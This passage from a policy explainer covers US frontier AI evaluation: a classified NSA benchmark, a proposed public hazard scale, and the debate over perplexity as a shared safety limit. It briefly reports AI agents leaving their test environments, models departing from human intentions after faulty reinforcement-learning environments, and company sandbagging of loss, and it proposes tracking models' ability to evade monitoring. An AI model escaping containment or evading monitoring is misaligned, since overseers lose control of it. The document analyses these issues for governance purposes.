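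If the 30 days are counted back from wider release, a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview could come before the government's review begins. A model can do harm at that stage if someone steals it or misuses their access. Thirty days is also too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, though it is enough for automated tests.

Officials finalised the framework in August and did not publish it.

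Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can decline to give early access but can't opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." It also reports that officials decide whether it is appropriate to tell a developer the result of the assessment.

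### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good security reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A realistic cyber benchmark may contain unfixed software flaws, and a list of the attacks an agency worries about most would help attackers. Published tasks also leak into training data. Secrecy lets the NSA use intelligence about real attackers to set the threshold without revealing what it knows.

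The objection is that one body sets the standard, applies it and faces no informed challenge. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises this combination of a classified benchmark and a final decision by the NSA director. Even competent testers acting in good faith make mistakes that change results, as METR did when it fitted its time-horizon curves. An outsider could reanalyse METR's horizons because the data were available, but nobody outside the government can do the same for the NSA's benchmark. A developer that doesn't know its model was assessed also can't point out that the scaffold was broken.

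The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it could find a strong hacking model useful as well as dangerous. This need not bias its threshold, but it is a reason to want a second opinion.

Most arguments for secrecy concern the tasks and apply much less to the method. The government could, without helping an attacker, publish the number of tasks, the computing budget, the kind of human baseline and the rule for combining results. It might still reasonably withhold the exact pass mark, because a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it. A team with security clearance at NIST, or at an allied institute such as AISI, could rerun a sample of the tests and publish a short statement on whether its results matched the original ones, much like the statements STREAM proposes for secret details in model reports. The order already allows officials to share assessments with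 developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some of this would not require a new order.

The lack of checking matters more when a designation has more serious consequences. Under the present order, a wrong decision leads to an unnecessary request for access or a missed chance to ask for it. The case for an independent check would be far stronger if Congress gave the government the power to block releases, as the Senate negotiators want, and officials used a classified benchmark to decide when to do so. A company could then have a release blocked because of a score it had never seen.

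### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November, proposes making the dangerous levels public and says there is "no common measuring stick" for AI. It names no author or organisation, so readers can't tell who is claiming to draw on decades of national security expertise. It is separate from Senator Maria Cantwell's six-principle framework, published in October and described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

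The paper proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into practice. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match the risk. This division of work partly answers the objection to the classified benchmark, because people other than those who apply the standard could read it.

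The paper names the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as models for its scale. The two systems work quite differently.

The nuclear categories are based on a physical quantity. Inspectors can measure how much of each radioactive material a building holds, then use the physics of radiation to convert the amounts into a common unit, the dose a person might receive. Two competent teams should therefore put the same building in the same category. AI has no comparable quantity, so a virology score and a count of completed computer break-ins can't be converted into a common unit.

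Biosafety levels depend much more on judgement. Experts consider how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what work the laboratory will do. They then choose one of four levels, each essentially a list of precautions. Experts can place two microbes at level 3 if the same precautions suit both, without having to show that they are equally dangerous.

An AI scale of this second kind is more realistic. Agencies could agree, for example, that a model at level 3 needs strong protection against theft and tested filters on its output. They could then let specialists in biology and cyber decide separately which evidence puts a model at that level, so the domains would share a list of safeguards but not a score.

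Anthropic has already tried a similar scale, its AI Safety Levels, which it loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. The safeguards worked best, while placing models on the scale was harder. For example, Claude Opus 4's level was left undecided. Government agencies would have the same difficulty, although they would have less reason than a developer to settle doubtful cases in favour of release.

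The six-month deadline looks optimistic for testing the levels against real incidents. There are plenty of cybercrime cases, but no comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks. For loss of control, there are only a few near misses, such as the agents that left their test environments in July. The agencies would mostly have to test the levels for those two hazards against imagined cases.

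### Perplexity as a test case

A different kind of common scale would measure a single property of every model. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Perplexity is normally measured after the first stage, in three steps:

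1. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next.
2. The tester takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. The result is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity: *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, where *N* is the number of tokens.
3. Perplexity is *e*^*L*. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain.

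For example, if a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

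Perplexity avoids many of the measurement problems of dangerous-capability evaluations. It needs no scaffold, grader or human baseline. The test text can contain millions of tokens, so sampling error is very small. Perplexity is calculated without sampling answers from the model, and it is measured before the model has been trained to refuse. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

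Perplexity also has an advantage over the training-compute figures in the EU and Californian laws, because it reflects developers' progress in getting more from the same computing power. A model trained with 10^26 operations today is more capable than one trained with as many operations two years ago. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who makes this point and considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". The commentator doubts that it is exactly the right metric for pacing development, and Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several.

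Comparing models from different companies would still take some work. Anthropic can't test its models on OpenAI's private code, and models split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Developers would need a common text and a common unit, such as loss per character. They would also have to keep the text out of training data, so a trusted body would probably have to hold it. These problems are familiar and look easier to solve here than for a virology test.

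### Kaplan's reply

It is harder to tell whether a given perplexity indicates danger. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve, called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

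The first is that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from a general capability index that Anthropic uses, and Lorica supplies the comparison between GPT-4o and o3:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
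| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Measuring loss more precisely would not help, because a limit set between the two models' losses would lead to the same mistake every time, even with perfect measurement.

The models in the table are old, and four examples from one company don't show how often such reversals happen, but they do show that two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. The capability score doesn't measure danger either. It combines general benchmarks, so a model could gain ten points through better mathematics without becoming more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

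Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. A developer might, for example, move some of the most useful text from pretraining to a later stage. Companies that game benchmarks usually try to raise their scores, but under a safety limit a developer gains by making its model look weak, which is sandbagging by the company instead of the model.

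The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining, even if everyone obeyed it, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions, so the remaining progress could become riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

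The first objection is the strongest, because it applies even if every company is honest. The second is serious but depends on enforcement, since inspectors with access to training records could look for changes that raise the loss without weakening the model, though they would need considerable expertise to spot them. The third is a prediction about how companies would respond, and it assumes they would not limit reinforcement learning as well. Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but the argument about loss and ability is easy to check against other models whose developers publish both figures.

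Perplexity could still be useful in safety rules, and Pachocki proposed it alongside other measurements. It could help decide which models need closer examination, as training compute does in the EU and California. Some errors are acceptable for that purpose, as long as the limit is low enough and a second measure catches models like o3. Perplexity is much less suitable for deciding that a model is safe to release, because a model can stay under the limit and still become more dangerous in the second stage of training.

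Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also wants more attention to the share of development work that AI does and to progress in monitoring. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are harder to pin down. Two laboratories could agree precisely on a model's perplexity and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. They would agree that a high value for research acceleration was worrying, but they would have to argue about what the value was. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, fell on both sides of the company's threshold, depending on the method.
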